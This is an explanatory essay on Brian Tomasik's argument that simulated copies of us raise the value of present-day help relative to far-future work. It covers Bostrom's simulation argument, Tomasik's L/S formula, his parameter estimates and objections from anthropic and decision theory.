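# Brian Tomasik's "How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism"

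## What the essay compares, and the ideas it starts from

Brian Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, argues that altruists should be less sure that the distant future matters overwhelmingly more than the present. If many copies of us live in short-lived computer simulations, the help we give now is repeated in each of them, which makes helping in the present more important relative to shaping the far future. Even so, he roughly estimates that work aimed at the far future matters about ten million times as much.

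Tomasik writes about how to reduce suffering, including that of wild animals and insects. He is a negative utilitarian, meaning he cares far more about preventing suffering than about creating happiness. From about 2006 to 2013, by his own account, he held something like the view that the essay criticises. He dates the first ideas for the essay to 2013 and 2014, wrote it in June 2016 and last updated it in March 2018. It is hosted by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group he helped set up under its earlier name, the Foundational Research Institute. A companion essay on his own website compares short-term and far-future charity more broadly.

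### The case for the far future

That view starts from the estimate that around 10^52 people could still come to exist if humanity or its descendants settle space. The estimate is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, and Tomasik takes it from an article by the journalist Dylan Matthews. The view also uses expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a project has one chance in 10^30 of improving all those lives. In expectation it improves 10^22 of them, more than a trillion times the number of people now alive. Even if the estimate of the project's chances is a billion times too high, the project still does more expected good than anything one could do for the eight billion people alive today.

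Greaves and MacAskill (2021) give the careful modern statement of this position in *The case for strong longtermism*. Their thesis is about the most important decisions people face today, such as how a society or a philanthropist should spend money, or which career to choose. They claim that in these decisions, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, which begins about a century from now, and does much more good there than in the near future. They judge options by the results one can expect at the time of choosing.

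Their estimates of the number of future lives are much smaller than 10^52. They assume at least 10^24 expected lives in their main estimate, and also test the argument with 10^18 and 10^14. Their near-term comparison is insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Finding the remaining large asteroids that might hit the Earth would add about 300,000 future lives per $100 on the main estimate and 0.3 on the 10^18 estimate, both better than bednets. On the 10^14 estimate it would add only 0.00003, which is worse than bednets. The argument therefore depends heavily on the size of the future, but it doesn't need the most extreme estimate.

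Far-future fanaticism is Tomasik's name for the stronger view that what our actions do for beings alive today is negligible, except insofar as it changes what happens later. Greaves and MacAskill make only a comparative claim about certain decisions, and they deny that the available near-term benefits are small in absolute terms. Supporters of their thesis still debate how far it reaches. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney describe a gap between the minimal form that the standard arguments support and a more expansive one, and they come to no firm conclusion about which is more plausible.

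Tomasik argues against the claim that one action could be, say, 10^30 times as important as another, a kind of claim he thinks we should distrust from the outset. A ratio of ten million to one is far too small to support that claim, but it is large enough for strong longtermism, which only requires the far future to matter much more than the near term.

Tomasik borrowed the word "fanaticism" from Bostrom, whose use of it is easy to confuse with another in decision theory. Decision theorists call a theory fanatical if it tells you to give up a large, certain good for a tiny chance of a sufficiently large one. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of choosing between saving a thousand people for sure and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but it will almost certainly save no one. They regard discomfort with such gambles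 as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail, though they tentatively conclude that it doesn't. Tomasik doesn't address this objection. He uses expected value but disputes the quantities that people put into it.

### The simulation argument

The quantity he disputes depends on an argument from Bostrom's *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003). Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilizations like ours survive to technological maturity, almost none of the survivors run ancestor simulations (detailed simulations of people at a stage like ours), or we are almost certainly living in such a simulation.

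The argument assumes one premise from the philosophy of mind, that a computer running a sufficiently detailed replica of a brain would have experiences. Bostrom takes this as given. He estimates that replaying the entire mental history of humankind would take between 10^33 and 10^36 operations, and that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10^42 per second. One such machine could replay that history in a second using less than a millionth of its capacity, and a mature civilization might build astronomical numbers of them.

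The average number of ancestor simulations per civilization at our stage, s, is the product of three numbers: the share of civilizations that reach maturity, the share of those that care to run ancestor simulations, and the number of simulations that each interested civilization runs. The fraction of people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is then s/(s + 1). If only one civilization in a hundred reaches maturity, only one in a thousand of those is interested, and each interested civilization runs a billion simulations, then s is 10,000 and 99.99% of people like us are simulated. The fraction can be low only if one of the two shares is close to zero, and those two cases are the first two possibilities on Bostrom's list.

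Bostrom uses a principle of indifference to get from the fraction of people in simulations to a belief about oneself: if a fraction x of people like you live in simulations, and you have no evidence about which group you belong to, you should believe with probability x that you live in one. He suggested spreading belief roughly evenly over the three possibilities, rather than concluding that we live in a simulation. Tomasik's argument needs only a small probability, much less than a third, that simulations are common.

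Tomasik's argument also needs the simulations to be short, and here too he draws on Bostrom. A simulated civilization might mature and run simulations of its own, so that reality has many levels. Computers in basement reality, the one level that nobody simulates, would have to supply the computing power for all the others. Simulating even one mature civilization might take too much computing power, in which case the simulators could be expected to end the simulation at about the time the civilization inside it was ready to mature. Tomasik adds that the computing power for one long simulation could run a great many short ones. A typical simulated Earth would then have a twenty-first century much like ours and almost nothing after it.

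Bostrom thought that the practical consequences of living in a simulation were "not all that radical". Tomasik disagrees, and his reasons depend on the idea of a copy. A copy of you, in his sense, is any physical system whose high-level decision-making mirrors yours so exactly that it decides whatever you decide. It may be made of cells or transistors. It need not share your surroundings, only what you currently perceive and do, and perhaps only for a short time. Bostrom's principle covers what you should believe about which of these beings you are, and the idea of a copy adds that they all make the same choice you do.

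### Where the argument came from

Several people had parts of this argument before Tomasik. The earliest he cites is the economist Robin Hanson, who was responding to a draft of Bostrom's paper. In *How To Live In A Simulation*, Hanson (2001) argued that a sensible person makes decisions by averaging over all the worlds they might be in, weighted by probability, so even a modest chance of being simulated should affect what they do somewhat. His example is a simulated party at the turn of the millennium, staged to amuse one guest from the future. The simulation might last a single night and contain only the people in the building. Anyone who knew they were at that party would have little reason to save for retirement or help the poor in Ethiopia, because they would never reach retirement and the simulation would not include Ethiopia.

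Nobody knows anything that specific, but Hanson thought the possibilities lean the same way on average. If few simulations run through all of human history, your world is more likely to end soon than you would otherwise think, and you should "live more for today". He also recognized that most of the advice would no longer apply if every simulation faithfully reproduced all of history, including the indefinite future.

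Hanson mostly advised people on how to get what they ordinarily want, such as a long life and a good reputation. His recommendations include "Care less about others," because distant strangers may be crude fakes. An altruist can accept his point about time and still resist this recommendation. Much of Tomasik's case depends on the strangers and animals being real.

Pablo Stafforini, a writer in the same circle of altruists, applied the simulation argument to ethics in *The simulation argument and human extinction*, a post on the utilitarian forum Felicifia from May 2013 or earlier. He went through Bostrom's three possibilities and found that extinction is about as bad as classical utilitarians believe only on the second. If nearly all civilizations fail, ours probably has no vast future to lose, and if we are simulated, our world was probably going to stop anyway. Tomasik credits this post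 with starting him on the topic. He would probably prefer that nobody colonize space, given how much suffering might go with it, so preventing extinction was never his aim. But the point also applies to attempts to make a long future less bad, since they too are wasted if the world has no long future.

The LessWrong commenter steven0461 came closest to the finished argument. In a post defending the importance of the far future, he noted that if civilizations spend a substantial part of their resources on ancestor simulations, each simulated world can affect what happens to only a small part of those resources. He thought this deserved more analysis and did not base an argument on it. Elsewhere he asked the underlying question, which Tomasik uses as an epigraph: can one get more value from controlling structures that probably exist many times over, or from a tiny probability of controlling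 everything?

The last idea the essay starts from comes from a debate about Pascal's mugging, a puzzle named by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if you refuse, to use powers from outside our universe to harm a number of people too large to write out. You don't believe him, but the number is so large that any ordinary degree of disbelief leaves the expected harm enormous, so it seems you should pay. Hanson proposed that the probability should shrink as the number of victims grows, because what a random person claims to be able to do has little correlation with what happens to that many people. If N people exist, they cannot all have sole control over the rest, so the chance that you are the one in control is something like k/N for some constant k. Multiplying that chance by the N lives at stake cancels N, so the expected harm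 stays at k however large a number the mugger names.

Yudkowsky called this a leverage penalty and saw a problem with it. Someone who applies it strictly will refuse to believe they can help an enormous number of people, even when the evidence is overwhelming. Tomasik thinks simulations and similar cases produce much the same penalty without anyone having to build it into their prior beliefs. A universe with room for that many victims also has room for a proportionate number of people who are being lied to or pranked, or who are dreaming or hallucinating, and nearly everyone who seems to be in your position is one of these deceived or mistaken people.

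A similar problem arises with the far future. The few tens of billions of people living on Earth over the next few centuries appear able to determine the fate of 10^52 others. That is an astonishing position, and for each real Earth there may be a great many simulated ones whose inhabitants have the same impression. Tomasik considers far-future fanaticism only a mild version of the mugging, because the claim that we can affect the future is vastly more believable than the mugger's story.

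### From less influence on the future to more influence on the present

The possibility that we are in a simulation lowers the influence we can expect to have on the future. Yudkowsky described this effect as dilution. If your present experience occurs in 10^20 ancestor simulations for each time it occurs in basement reality, your probable influence on the future shrinks accordingly, though he added that it might still be large. One reply is that we should act as though we live in basement reality anyway, because only there could our actions have astronomically large effects. Tomasik quotes a remark of Michael Vassar's about a man who believes he is Napoleon and knows that everyone else who believes this is in a mental institution. The man should still act like Napoleon, because if he is right, his actions matter a lot.

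Tomasik's own contribution is to deny that last clause. Suppose there are 999 simulated Earths for every real one, all with copies of you on them. If you work for the far future, all thousand copies of you do so, but the work has its effect only on the one Earth that has a far future. If you relieve some suffering this year, all thousand copies relieve suffering on their own Earths. The simulations therefore multiply the value of the short-term work by a thousand and leave the value of the far-future work unchanged. With astronomical numbers of simulations, the short-term work becomes astronomically valuable too, and can rival the far-future work.

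This version of the argument assumes that you should choose as though you were all your copies, which some philosophers dispute. Someone who thinks of themselves as one of the thousand would say that far-future work has one chance in a thousand of mattering, while helping now matters whichever one they are. In this example, both views reduce the value of far-future work relative to helping now by a factor of a thousand.

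Tomasik compares two actions. One is replacing grass lawns with gravel, so that fewer insects live and suffer there. The other is spreading the idea that it is wrong to run detailed simulations of ecosystems, whether for science, for entertainment or out of reverence for nature, because the simulated wild animals would suffer. These examples suit the comparison, though many readers will find them eccentric. Both actions help bugs and address the same kind of harm, so they differ mainly in when the help arrives. A reader who doubts that insects suffer can substitute bednets and asteroid detection, though these match less closely.

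Tomasik assumes, though he knows it is false, that gravel helps only bugs alive in the short run and that the campaign helps only those in the far future. If gravel became popular, it might affect what later generations think about nature, and a campaign about simulated animals might make someone kinder to real ones. He sees these side effects as another reason to doubt that any charity is 10^30 times better than another, since even the charity most focused on the short run has some effect on the far future.

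The gravel also has to spare insects inside the simulations. It can't do so in a simulation like Hanson's party, which extends only a little way past the windows and has no insects in the lawn. Tomasik therefore counts only simulations that run for at least a few decades and include most of the Earth's animals in some detail.

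## How to calculate the far future's advantage over help now

How the value of gravel lawns compares with that of a campaign about simulated ecosystems depends on how many simulated Earths there are for each real one, and on how much experience lies ahead of the real one. Tomasik measures both in sent-years. One sent-year is the amount of experience in a year of a typical biological human's life, weighted by the complexity of the mind that has it. If a fly's mind is a hundredth as complex as a human's, a figure he uses only for illustration, then a hundred flies living for a year have one sent-year in total. He uses the same unit for computers, since a program that performs fewer operations than another may still contain more experience.

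E is the amount of experience on Earth in the next century or two, including that of animals. N is the average amount of experience that a civilization about to colonize space will later compute. The average includes civilizations that die out before colonizing space, because we don't know whether humanity will survive or how large its computers will become. Tomasik assumes that most suffering in the far future will occur in such computations.

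### The derivation

A real planet at our stage has N sent-years ahead of it. A share F of these, or F × N sent-years, goes to detailed simulations of planets that are themselves about to colonize space. Each simulated planet contains about as many sent-years as a real one, E, so there are F × N / E simulated planets for each real one. If simulators choose planets in proportion to how common each kind is, the same ratio holds for simulated Earths to real Earths.

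If all your copies work for the far future, only the one on the real Earth has any effect. It can influence N sent-years, each of which matters T times as much as a present one. D is a discount for how much harder it is to help beings so far away, so the total value, L, is N × T × D.

If all your copies help in the short term instead, each of them helps on a planet with E sent-years. The real Earth contributes E and the simulated Earths together contribute F × N, so the total value, S, is E + F × N. Dividing L by S, and then dividing top and bottom by N, gives:

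L/S = T × D / (E/N + F)

No one can improve all the experience on a planet. Someone who persuades a few neighbours to lay gravel, for example, affects a minute share of E. The formula assumes that the same effort spent on the far future would affect the same share of N, and D accounts for any shortfall. The share cancels, so L/S directly compares two efforts of equal size and isn't a multiplier to apply to some other estimate of what far-future work is worth.

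### Why the size of the future drops out

Suppose N is 10^30 times as large as E and F is one in a million, so there are 10^24 simulated Earths for each real one. If the future were a thousand times larger, far-future work would be a thousand times as valuable. But there would also be a thousand times as many simulated Earths, so short-term help would be a thousand times as valuable too, and the ratio would stay the same. Whenever F is much larger than E/N, the formula reduces to T × D / F, which does not contain N.

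Tomasik puts E/N at perhaps less than 10^-30. In *How many lives does the future hold?*, Newberry (2021) independently estimated about 10^30 future lives, compared with roughly 10^10 lives per century on Earth now. Counting only humans, that makes E/N about 10^-20, ten billion times Tomasik's figure. In Newberry's largest scenario, digital people spread through all the galaxies within reach and the future holds 10^54 lives, which would make E/N about 10^-44. If F is one in a million, the differences among these figures have no practical effect.

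The size of the future matters again if F is no larger than E/N. Newberry expects at least 10^14 lives if humanity never leaves Earth. If that were the typical future, E/N would be about 10^-4, larger than an F of one in a million. If nobody ever simulates planets like ours, F is zero and L/S becomes T × D × N/E, which grows without limit as the future grows. Tomasik acknowledges that far-future fanaticism would then be correct.

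### The longer version in the essay

The essay on the Center on Long-Term Risk site reaches this formula by a longer route, through the probability that you are a biological human, P_b. It needs three more fractions. f_C is the share of civilizations that began as humans on Earth, f_E is the share of Earth's experience that belongs to humans, and f_N is the share of all computed experience that belongs to simulated humans who think they are on Earth. Leaving out simulations that contain only a few people, the probability is the biological human experience divided by the biological and simulated human experience together:

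P_b = (f_C × E × f_E) / (N × f_N + f_C × E × f_E)

Far-future work has value only if you are biological, so its expected value, L, is P_b × N × T × D. Short-term help has value E whether or not you are biological, so S is E. The ratio L/S is therefore P_b × N × T × D / E.

Tomasik illustrates this with a miniature universe of four civilizations, one of them human, which compute an average of 6.5 × E each. It contains one real Earth and three simulated ones, so P_b is 1/4 and L/S is 1/4 × 6.5 × T × D, or about 1.6 × T × D. Together, the civilizations compute 26 × E of experience. If they simulate each of the four home planets three times, the simulations make up 12 × E of that, so F is 12/26. The short formula, T × D / (1/6.5 + 12/26), then also gives about 1.6 × T × D.

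Two simplifying assumptions reduce the long formula to the short one. The first is that simulators run each kind of planet in proportion to how many real ones there are. This would be true if every civilization simulated all the others in proportion to their numbers, if only the descendants of humans simulated Earth and they spent a typical amount of computing power on it, or if some mixture of these happened. The second is that the dominant species has about the same share of the experience on other such planets as humans have on Earth. F can then cover whole planets, including their wild animals.

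### Two methods with the same result

Tomasik's calculation with P_b uses the self-sampling assumption, the rule that you should reason as if you were drawn at random from the actual observers in your reference class. His reference class is humans who think they are on Earth before anyone has colonized space. He had already given up this way of reasoning when he wrote the essay, but he included it because scholars know it well.

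Tomasik prefers an approach inspired by Stuart Armstrong's 2011 anthropic decision theory, which treats you as all your copies at once. He supposes that your copies make up a constant share of all human experience, whether biological or simulated. That should be roughly right, because a detailed simulation of the Earth in 2016 would contain about seven billion people, including you. He then multiplies the value of each action by the number of copies for which it works. The constant share cancels, so L/S is the same as before.

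Tomasik also considers simulated people who are too different from you to count as copies, though you can't tell whether you are one of them. Suppose the simulated people are all alike but differ from the biological ones, and you think you're equally likely to be either kind. L and S are then both multiplied by one half, which cancels. If the simulated people all differ from one another, the probability of being biological is P_b again and the first calculation applies. He hasn't checked every case, but he thinks the result is fairly robust. All of this holds for a fixed F. When F is uncertain, the two methods can give very different answers.

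### The values Tomasik chooses

Tomasik sets D at 10^-3, the product of two factors. The first, 0.1, reflects how hard it is to know whether an action will do good or harm in the far future. Someone might give an action a 75% chance of reducing wild-animal populations in the short run and a 25% chance of increasing them, a margin of 50 percentage points. On many far-future questions, Tomasik is more like 53% confident of doing good, a margin of 6 points, which is roughly a tenth as large. This factor is very sensitive to small changes in confidence. At 50.3%, the margin would be 0.6 points and D would be ten times smaller.

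The second factor, 0.01, allows for influence that doesn't last. Later generations may have different values and undo what we do, though there will be fewer of them before advanced AI if it arrives sooner. The AI may not adopt the values of the people before it. Even if it does, its goals may drift over thousands or millions of years, perhaps because goals are very hard to preserve, or because racing against aliens to improve itself makes it harder to keep them fixed. Tomasik notes that people who want to prevent human extinction may not need to discount as much, since survival is less vulnerable to drift than attempts to change future values.

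Tomasik sets T, how much more it matters to influence a unit of far-future experience than a unit of present experience, at 10^4. Future minds may feel things far more intensely than we do, for instance if people put copies of themselves in virtual worlds designed for strong emotion. A programmed mind's experiences may also be easier to control than an animal's. To get 10^4, Tomasik supposes that 0.01% of future experience is 10^8 times as intense as the average on Earth, which adds 10^4 to the future average, while everything else adds about 1. T would be much closer to 1 if advanced civilizations ran most of their simulations for scientific or historical research, or if much of the experience occurred in simple subroutines with mild feelings. Nearly all of T depends on the extremely intense experiences, and Tomasik gives no evidence that they are possible.

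Tomasik sets F, the share of computing resources that goes to planets like ours, at 10^-6, but he calls it very unclear and thinks it might be close to 100% or below 10^-15. His estimate assumes that all ancestor simulations together take up 10^-4 of computed experience. He thinks this is probably too high, but it would be the average if, for example, there were a 0.05% chance that advanced civilizations devote 20% of their computed experience to such simulations. He then assumes that only 1% of these simulations show a planet about to colonize space, since others may cover the origin of life, prehistory, or the years just after a civilization's technology takes off. Critics have argued that F is far smaller.

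With these values, L/S is 10^4 × 10^-3 / 10^-6 = 10^7, which is the ratio of ten million to one in favour of the far future.

Tomasik's inputs are guesses at expected values, and his medians would be lower. The difference can be huge because a small chance of an extreme value can account for most of an average. In his example for F, ancestor simulations take up a fifth of computed experience in one case out of 2,000, and the other 1,999 cases add nothing. Raising T and D towards their averages favours the far future, while raising F favours the present, so using expected values instead of medians doesn't push the result in only one direction. He says the proper method would be to calculate the full expected value of L and divide it by that of S, but that inventing complete probability distributions would be complicated.

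### How far the inputs move the answer

Tomasik had already published a simpler version of the calculation in an online comment, which he suggests may be easier to follow. It leaves out other civilizations and measures everything in multiples of the human population of 2014, so the present counts as 1 and the future as N. The ratio is i × e / f, where i is the greater intensity of future experience, e is the discount for how hard the future is to influence, and f is the share of future people who are simulated and think they are living around 2014. These correspond closely to T, D and F. When he tried i = 10^2, e = 10^-6 and f = 10^-4, the ratio was exactly 1, which makes the two kinds of work equally valuable.

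Those numbers were only an example, and the essay's numbers are largely examples too. Between the two versions, the intensity rose by a factor of 100, the discount became 1,000 times milder, and the share of simulations fell by a factor of 100, which together account for the whole ten-million-fold difference.

The table below keeps T × D at 10, as in the essay, and E/N at 10^-30, and changes only F.

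| F | Simulated Earths for each real one | L/S |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10^31 |
| 10^-15 | 10^15 | 10^16 |
| 10^-6 | 10^24 | 10^7 |
| 1 | 10^30 | 10 |

The far future can have an enormous advantage even if simulations greatly outnumber real Earths. If F were 10^-27, there would be a thousand simulated Earths for each real one, and by Bostrom's principle of indifference you should be about 99.9% sure that you live in a simulation. L/S would still be about 10^28. Short-term help becomes competitive only if simulations of planets like ours take up a substantial share of all the experience that advanced civilizations compute.

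### When short-term help would win

Tomasik writes that the calculation could have come out below 1 with other inputs. He doesn't give a break-even point, but it follows from the formula. Since E/N is negligible, short-term help is better only if T × D is smaller than F. Tomasik's T × D is 10, and F is a share, so it can't be larger than 1. With his values for T and D, focusing on the far future is therefore better whatever F is. If F is 10^-6, T × D would have to be below 10^-6 for short-term help to be better. That would happen if future experience mattered no more per unit than present experience and D were less than one in a million.

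The table's bottom row is a limiting case that couldn't quite occur with T at 10^4. If simulations of planets like ours made up all future experience, there would be no room for the extremely intense kind, and T would drop to about 1. With D still at 10^-3, short-term help would then be about a thousand times as valuable as far-future work. But the intense experience needs to be only 0.01% of the total, so F could be as high as 99.99% and still leave room for it.

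The break-even point also depends on the assumption that simulators treat all planets alike. If they ran Earth k times as often as the average planet of its kind, k × F would replace F in the formula. At Tomasik's other values, short-term help would win only if they ran Earth more than ten million times as often as the average planet. He thinks it unlikely from the outset that Earth is extremely popular with simulators.

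Tomasik says that without D, the far future would clearly matter more. A civilization's simulations have to fit within its N sent-years of computing, and it will probably compute other things as well. So the present-day experience that all your copies can reach is very likely less than the far-future experience that the real ones can reach. Short-term help can matter more only because we have a greater effect on the present and know more about whether that effect is good or bad. To prefer the gravel on these grounds, one would have to believe that our influence on the far future is much weaker or less predictable than Tomasik's one in a thousand, or that future experience is much less intense than he supposes.

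## How to test the assumptions behind the calculation

The simplest way to test an assumption is to change it and see how far L/S moves. Reasonable changes to T and D move it by a few powers of ten. Dropping the assumption that you choose for all your copies, or supposing that F is almost zero, can move it by twenty or more powers of ten.

### Choosing for all your copies

When you are unsure about F, it matters a great deal whether you think of yourself as one person who might be in a simulation or as all your copies at once. To take an example that is not Tomasik's, suppose you are 99% sure that nobody ever simulates planets like ours, so that F is 0, and you give the remaining 1% to his figure of 10^-6. T × D stays at 10 and E/N at 10^-30.

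If you choose for all your copies, far-future work is worth 10 × N whether or not there are simulations, because it affects the real Earth's future either way. Short-term help is worth only E if there are no simulations. If F is 10^-6, all your copies repeat the help on 10^24 simulated Earths, so it is worth about 10^-6 × N. A 1% chance of that is worth 10^-8 × N, and E is negligible beside it. L/S is therefore 10 / 10^-8, or 10^9.

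Now suppose you think of yourself as a single agent, use the self-sampling assumption and count only what you cause. Self-sampling gives no extra weight to a hypothesis for containing more observers, so you remain about 99% sure that you are on the real Earth. Far-future work keeps 99% of its value and short-term help is worth E wherever you are, so L/S is about 10^31 and the calculation again supports future fanaticism.

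The self-indication assumption brings the single agent back to 10^9. It multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers like you that would exist if it were true, and there would be about 10^24 times as many if F were 10^-6. The 1% becomes near-certainty, and your chance of being on the real Earth drops to about 10^-22. (Someone who did this and also chose for all their copies would be counting the copies twice.)

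| Initial credence that F is 10^-6 and not 0 | L/S for all copies, or for one agent using self-indication | L/S for one agent using self-sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10^11 | 10^31 |
| 1% | 10^9 | 10^31 |
| 50% | 2 × 10^7 | 5 × 10^30 |
| 99% | 10^7 | 10^29 |

The middle column matches Tomasik's rough rule of dividing L/S by the probability that F is moderately large. This is why he says the argument needs only a modest probability of simulations, such as 1% or 0.01%. The right-hand column hardly changes. L/S would fall to 10^9 only if a single agent using self-sampling were certain of the simulations to within one part in 10^22.

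Vassar's advice to the man who thinks he is Napoleon leads to the right-hand column. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik grants that this defence of fanaticism might work if you consider yourself only one of your copies, but he thinks it fails once you "correctly realize" that your thinking determines what all of them do.

Causal decision theorists would object to the word "correctly". They think you should count only what your act causes, and nothing you do here affects a computer in another galaxy. The usual test case is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact duplicate of yourself. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but duplicates always make the same choice, so if you cooperate, your duplicate will too. Someone who would cooperate for that reason has accepted most of what Tomasik's argument requires.

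Tomasik is less confident in his companion essay on short-term and far-future charity, where he concedes that this kind of argument fails if there is any non-tiny chance that our influence doesn't shrink in proportion to the size of the future. Common sense suggests that we can affect the next few billion years, and he finds it hard to give that view a probability below about 10^-30. He adds that this objection is itself a fanatical wager, but doesn't pursue the point. The concession does little to weaken the argument for someone who chooses for all their copies, because in the example above common sense has a 99% probability and the result is still 10^9.

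One participant in an online discussion of the essay said that the argument requires simulations to be disproportionately short-lived and requires us to have acausal influence over the agents in them, meaning that their choices are correlated with ours although ours don't cause them. The second requirement is slightly too strict, because the argument can rely on self-indication instead. But in the example, self-indication turns a 1% guess into near-certainty on no evidence except that you exist. Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher" reasons this way when he tells physicists not to bother with an experiment because the theory with a trillion times more observers is almost certainly true. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who defends self-indication in his Oxford doctoral thesis, suggests that we should consider accepting this consequence.

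Readers may not need to choose between the columns. The same participant pointed out that if acausal influence counts fully, it accounts for nearly all the expected value of anything we do. If you give only 10% credence to the view that you choose for all your copies and 90% to the causal, self-sampling view, and you can add up value across the two, then L/S in the example is at most about 10^10. To stay a fanatic, you would have to reject the all-copies view almost completely or refuse to average over decision theories. Some philosophers do refuse, because it isn't obvious that value under the two theories can be compared on a common scale.

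### How much computing goes to planets like ours

Another participant accepted the formula but thought F should be far below 10^-6. If the far future contains 10^30 times as much experience as this century, there is also 10^30 times as much later history to simulate. If simulators covered all periods in proportion, our period's share of the simulations would be about as small as its share of history, so F would be close to E/N. There would then be roughly one simulated Earth for each real one, and L/S would be about 5 × 10^30. Short-term help could compete only if D were extremely small.

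Tomasik doubts that simulators would cover history so evenly. Many programs on today's computers run only briefly while a few run for a long time, and company lifespans vary in the same way. He expects simulation lengths to follow a similar pattern, perhaps a power law. The period just before a civilization colonizes space should also be unusually interesting, because so much depends on its outcome. A simulation that starts from known conditions will also drift further from real history the longer it runs.

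Tomasik also expects long simulations to contain others, which have to be shorter or simpler at each level because less computing power is available. He quotes a calculation of how quickly the resources would otherwise run out. If every simulated world ran a million more, there would be 10^96 of them after 16 levels, ten thousand times the 10^92 bits of information that the physicist Seth Lloyd estimates are available for computation in the real universe. If the basement had no such limit, its inhabitants might simulate whole universes from beginning to end. But Tomasik thinks civilizations inside those universes would probably run simulations of their own, which would contain most of our copies.

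Long simulations would also give some of our simulated copies a far future to influence, which the formula leaves out. The omission is small because a civilization with N sent-years of computing can't simulate more than N sent-years of far future. Across all civilizations, this could at most double L, unless Earth is an unusually popular subject. Tomasik thinks simulating something like N/100 sent-years of far future is more likely. The length of simulations matters mainly through its effect on F. If nearly all simulations ran for a civilization's whole history, and only 10^-20 of the experience in them came before space colonization, F would be about 10^-20.

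Tomasik argues that F has a lower bound because some civilizations may value ancestor simulations for their own sake. F can't be lower than the share of all computing power that such civilizations control, multiplied by the share of it they spend on these simulations. He guesses that the result is no lower than 10^-15 or 10^-20, partly because at least one of today's roughly 10^10 people would probably want such simulations. This is weak support for his estimate, since a person who wants them may never control a ten-billionth of all computing power. If the bound holds, it caps L/S at somewhere between 10^16 and 10^21, given Tomasik's other values. That is far below 10^30, but hardly anyone who held the fanatical view would change their plans because of it.

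Tomasik mentions a harder case, in which civilizations have so much computing power that a tiny fraction of it satisfies all their interest in planets like ours. If, for example, they want a trillion simulated planets for each real one and no more, F is 10^12 × E/N, or 10^-18, and L/S is 10^19. A future ten times larger would make F ten times smaller and L/S ten times larger. The size of the future cancels out of the formula only if simulators spend a fixed share of their resources on planets like ours, however rich they become. Simulators motivated by scientific curiosity probably wouldn't, because after enough runs they would have little left to learn. The floor therefore depends on civilizations that value ancestor simulations for their own sake, which might keep spending a fixed share on them.

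None of these objections justifies being certain that F is tiny, and the average value of F is what matters for someone who chooses for all their copies. A person who is 99.9999% sure that F is close to E/N, and assigns the remaining one-in-a-million probability to F being 10^-6, has an average F of 10^-12 and an L/S of 10^13.

If almost every civilization dies out before it colonizes space, or finds that it can't, then N is small. Fewer simulations would exist, but this wouldn't strengthen the case for future fanaticism, because the far future would be small too. Tomasik allows that the far future could still matter a good deal more than the present if humanity lasted another hundred million years on Earth. But he thinks we could do little to affect such a future reliably, with a few possible exceptions such as carbon dioxide emissions.

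### What anyone can know about the simulators

A third participant thought it was a mistake to assign F any value. Most simulations people run today look nothing like human history. The typical simulated being so far is probably a background character in *World of Warcraft* or a zergling, one of the small expendable creatures in *StarCraft*. Games also tend to show battles and adventures, so people typing in an office seem unlikely subjects. A zergling that tried to work out why humans had made it would make almost no progress, and we may do no better, especially if there are many levels of simulation above us. On this view F is undefined rather than small, because any estimate depends on arbitrary assumptions about beings we know nothing about.

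The zerglings are not a problem for Tomasik's argument. They aren't copies of anyone, and they enter the calculation only as experience that doesn't count towards F. The argument also doesn't require most simulations to be of ancestors, or the simulators to be our descendants. The simulators could be aliens studying how life develops on different planets.

The objection that the assumptions are arbitrary is harder to answer. It makes the figure of ten million to one look much too precise, though Tomasik never claimed the figure was very reliable. But the objection doesn't support fanaticism, because the fanatic has to be confident that F is close to zero, and someone who knows nothing about the simulators can't be confident of that.

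The same critic suggested that a strong longtermist could accept all this without changing course, because L/S might still be vast. How large it is depends on how one averages. In the 99% example, the average of L/S over the two cases is about 10^31, but average L divided by average S is 10^9. The second is the right comparison for someone who chooses for all their copies and wants to do the most expected good, since the good an action does is L or S, not L/S.

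Philosophers have written less about F than about how likely it is that we live in a simulation. Keith Raymond Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, says Bostrom has defended a probability of about 20%, and David Chalmers has suggested 25% or more. Carlsmith thinks that on a standard picture of the world it is hard to get below about 10%. He also warns that the usual justifications for the argument can lead to a version of it that doesn't work. One difficulty is that our evidence about how much a civilization could compute comes from the world around us. If this world is a simulation, we may learn little from that evidence about the simulators' world.

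These probabilities are less useful for the calculation than they seem, since you could be nearly certain that you live in a simulation and still think F is far too small to help the case for the present. Riley Harris, in *Summary*, which covers Teruji Thomas's paper *Simulation Expectation*, notes that Bostrom's argument can only be as strong as our belief that simulated people greatly outnumber unsimulated people. Tomasik also needs a belief about how much of all future experience simulated people have. For a single agent using self-sampling, a 20% chance of living in a short simulation reduces the value of far-future work by only a fifth.

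### Whether the copies and those they help count

If digital minds have no experiences, helping simulated people achieves nothing, and neither does helping the digital minds that would probably make up most of the far future's population. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that digital minds are conscious. The simulated part of S and the digital part of L are then both multiplied by 0.3, so their ratio does not change. This uncertainty favours the far future only to the extent that you expect its inhabitants to be biological. Tomasik adds that some people see whether digital minds are conscious as a question of values, not fact. Averaging is then harder, because the result depends on whether you use the value of a biological mind or a digital mind as the unit. He suggests giving each view some influence over the decision.

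The objection from duplicates is more damaging. Some people think that a thousand identical minds having the same experience matter no more than one. On this view, if a thousand copies of you relieve the same suffering in a thousand identical simulations, they do only as much good as one copy would. Far-future minds might also be duplicates, in which case the two reductions could cancel. But a civilization might vary its minds to avoid repetition. In the extreme case, where all the simulated Earths are duplicates and all far-future minds are different, S shrinks back to E and L/S rises to 10^31.

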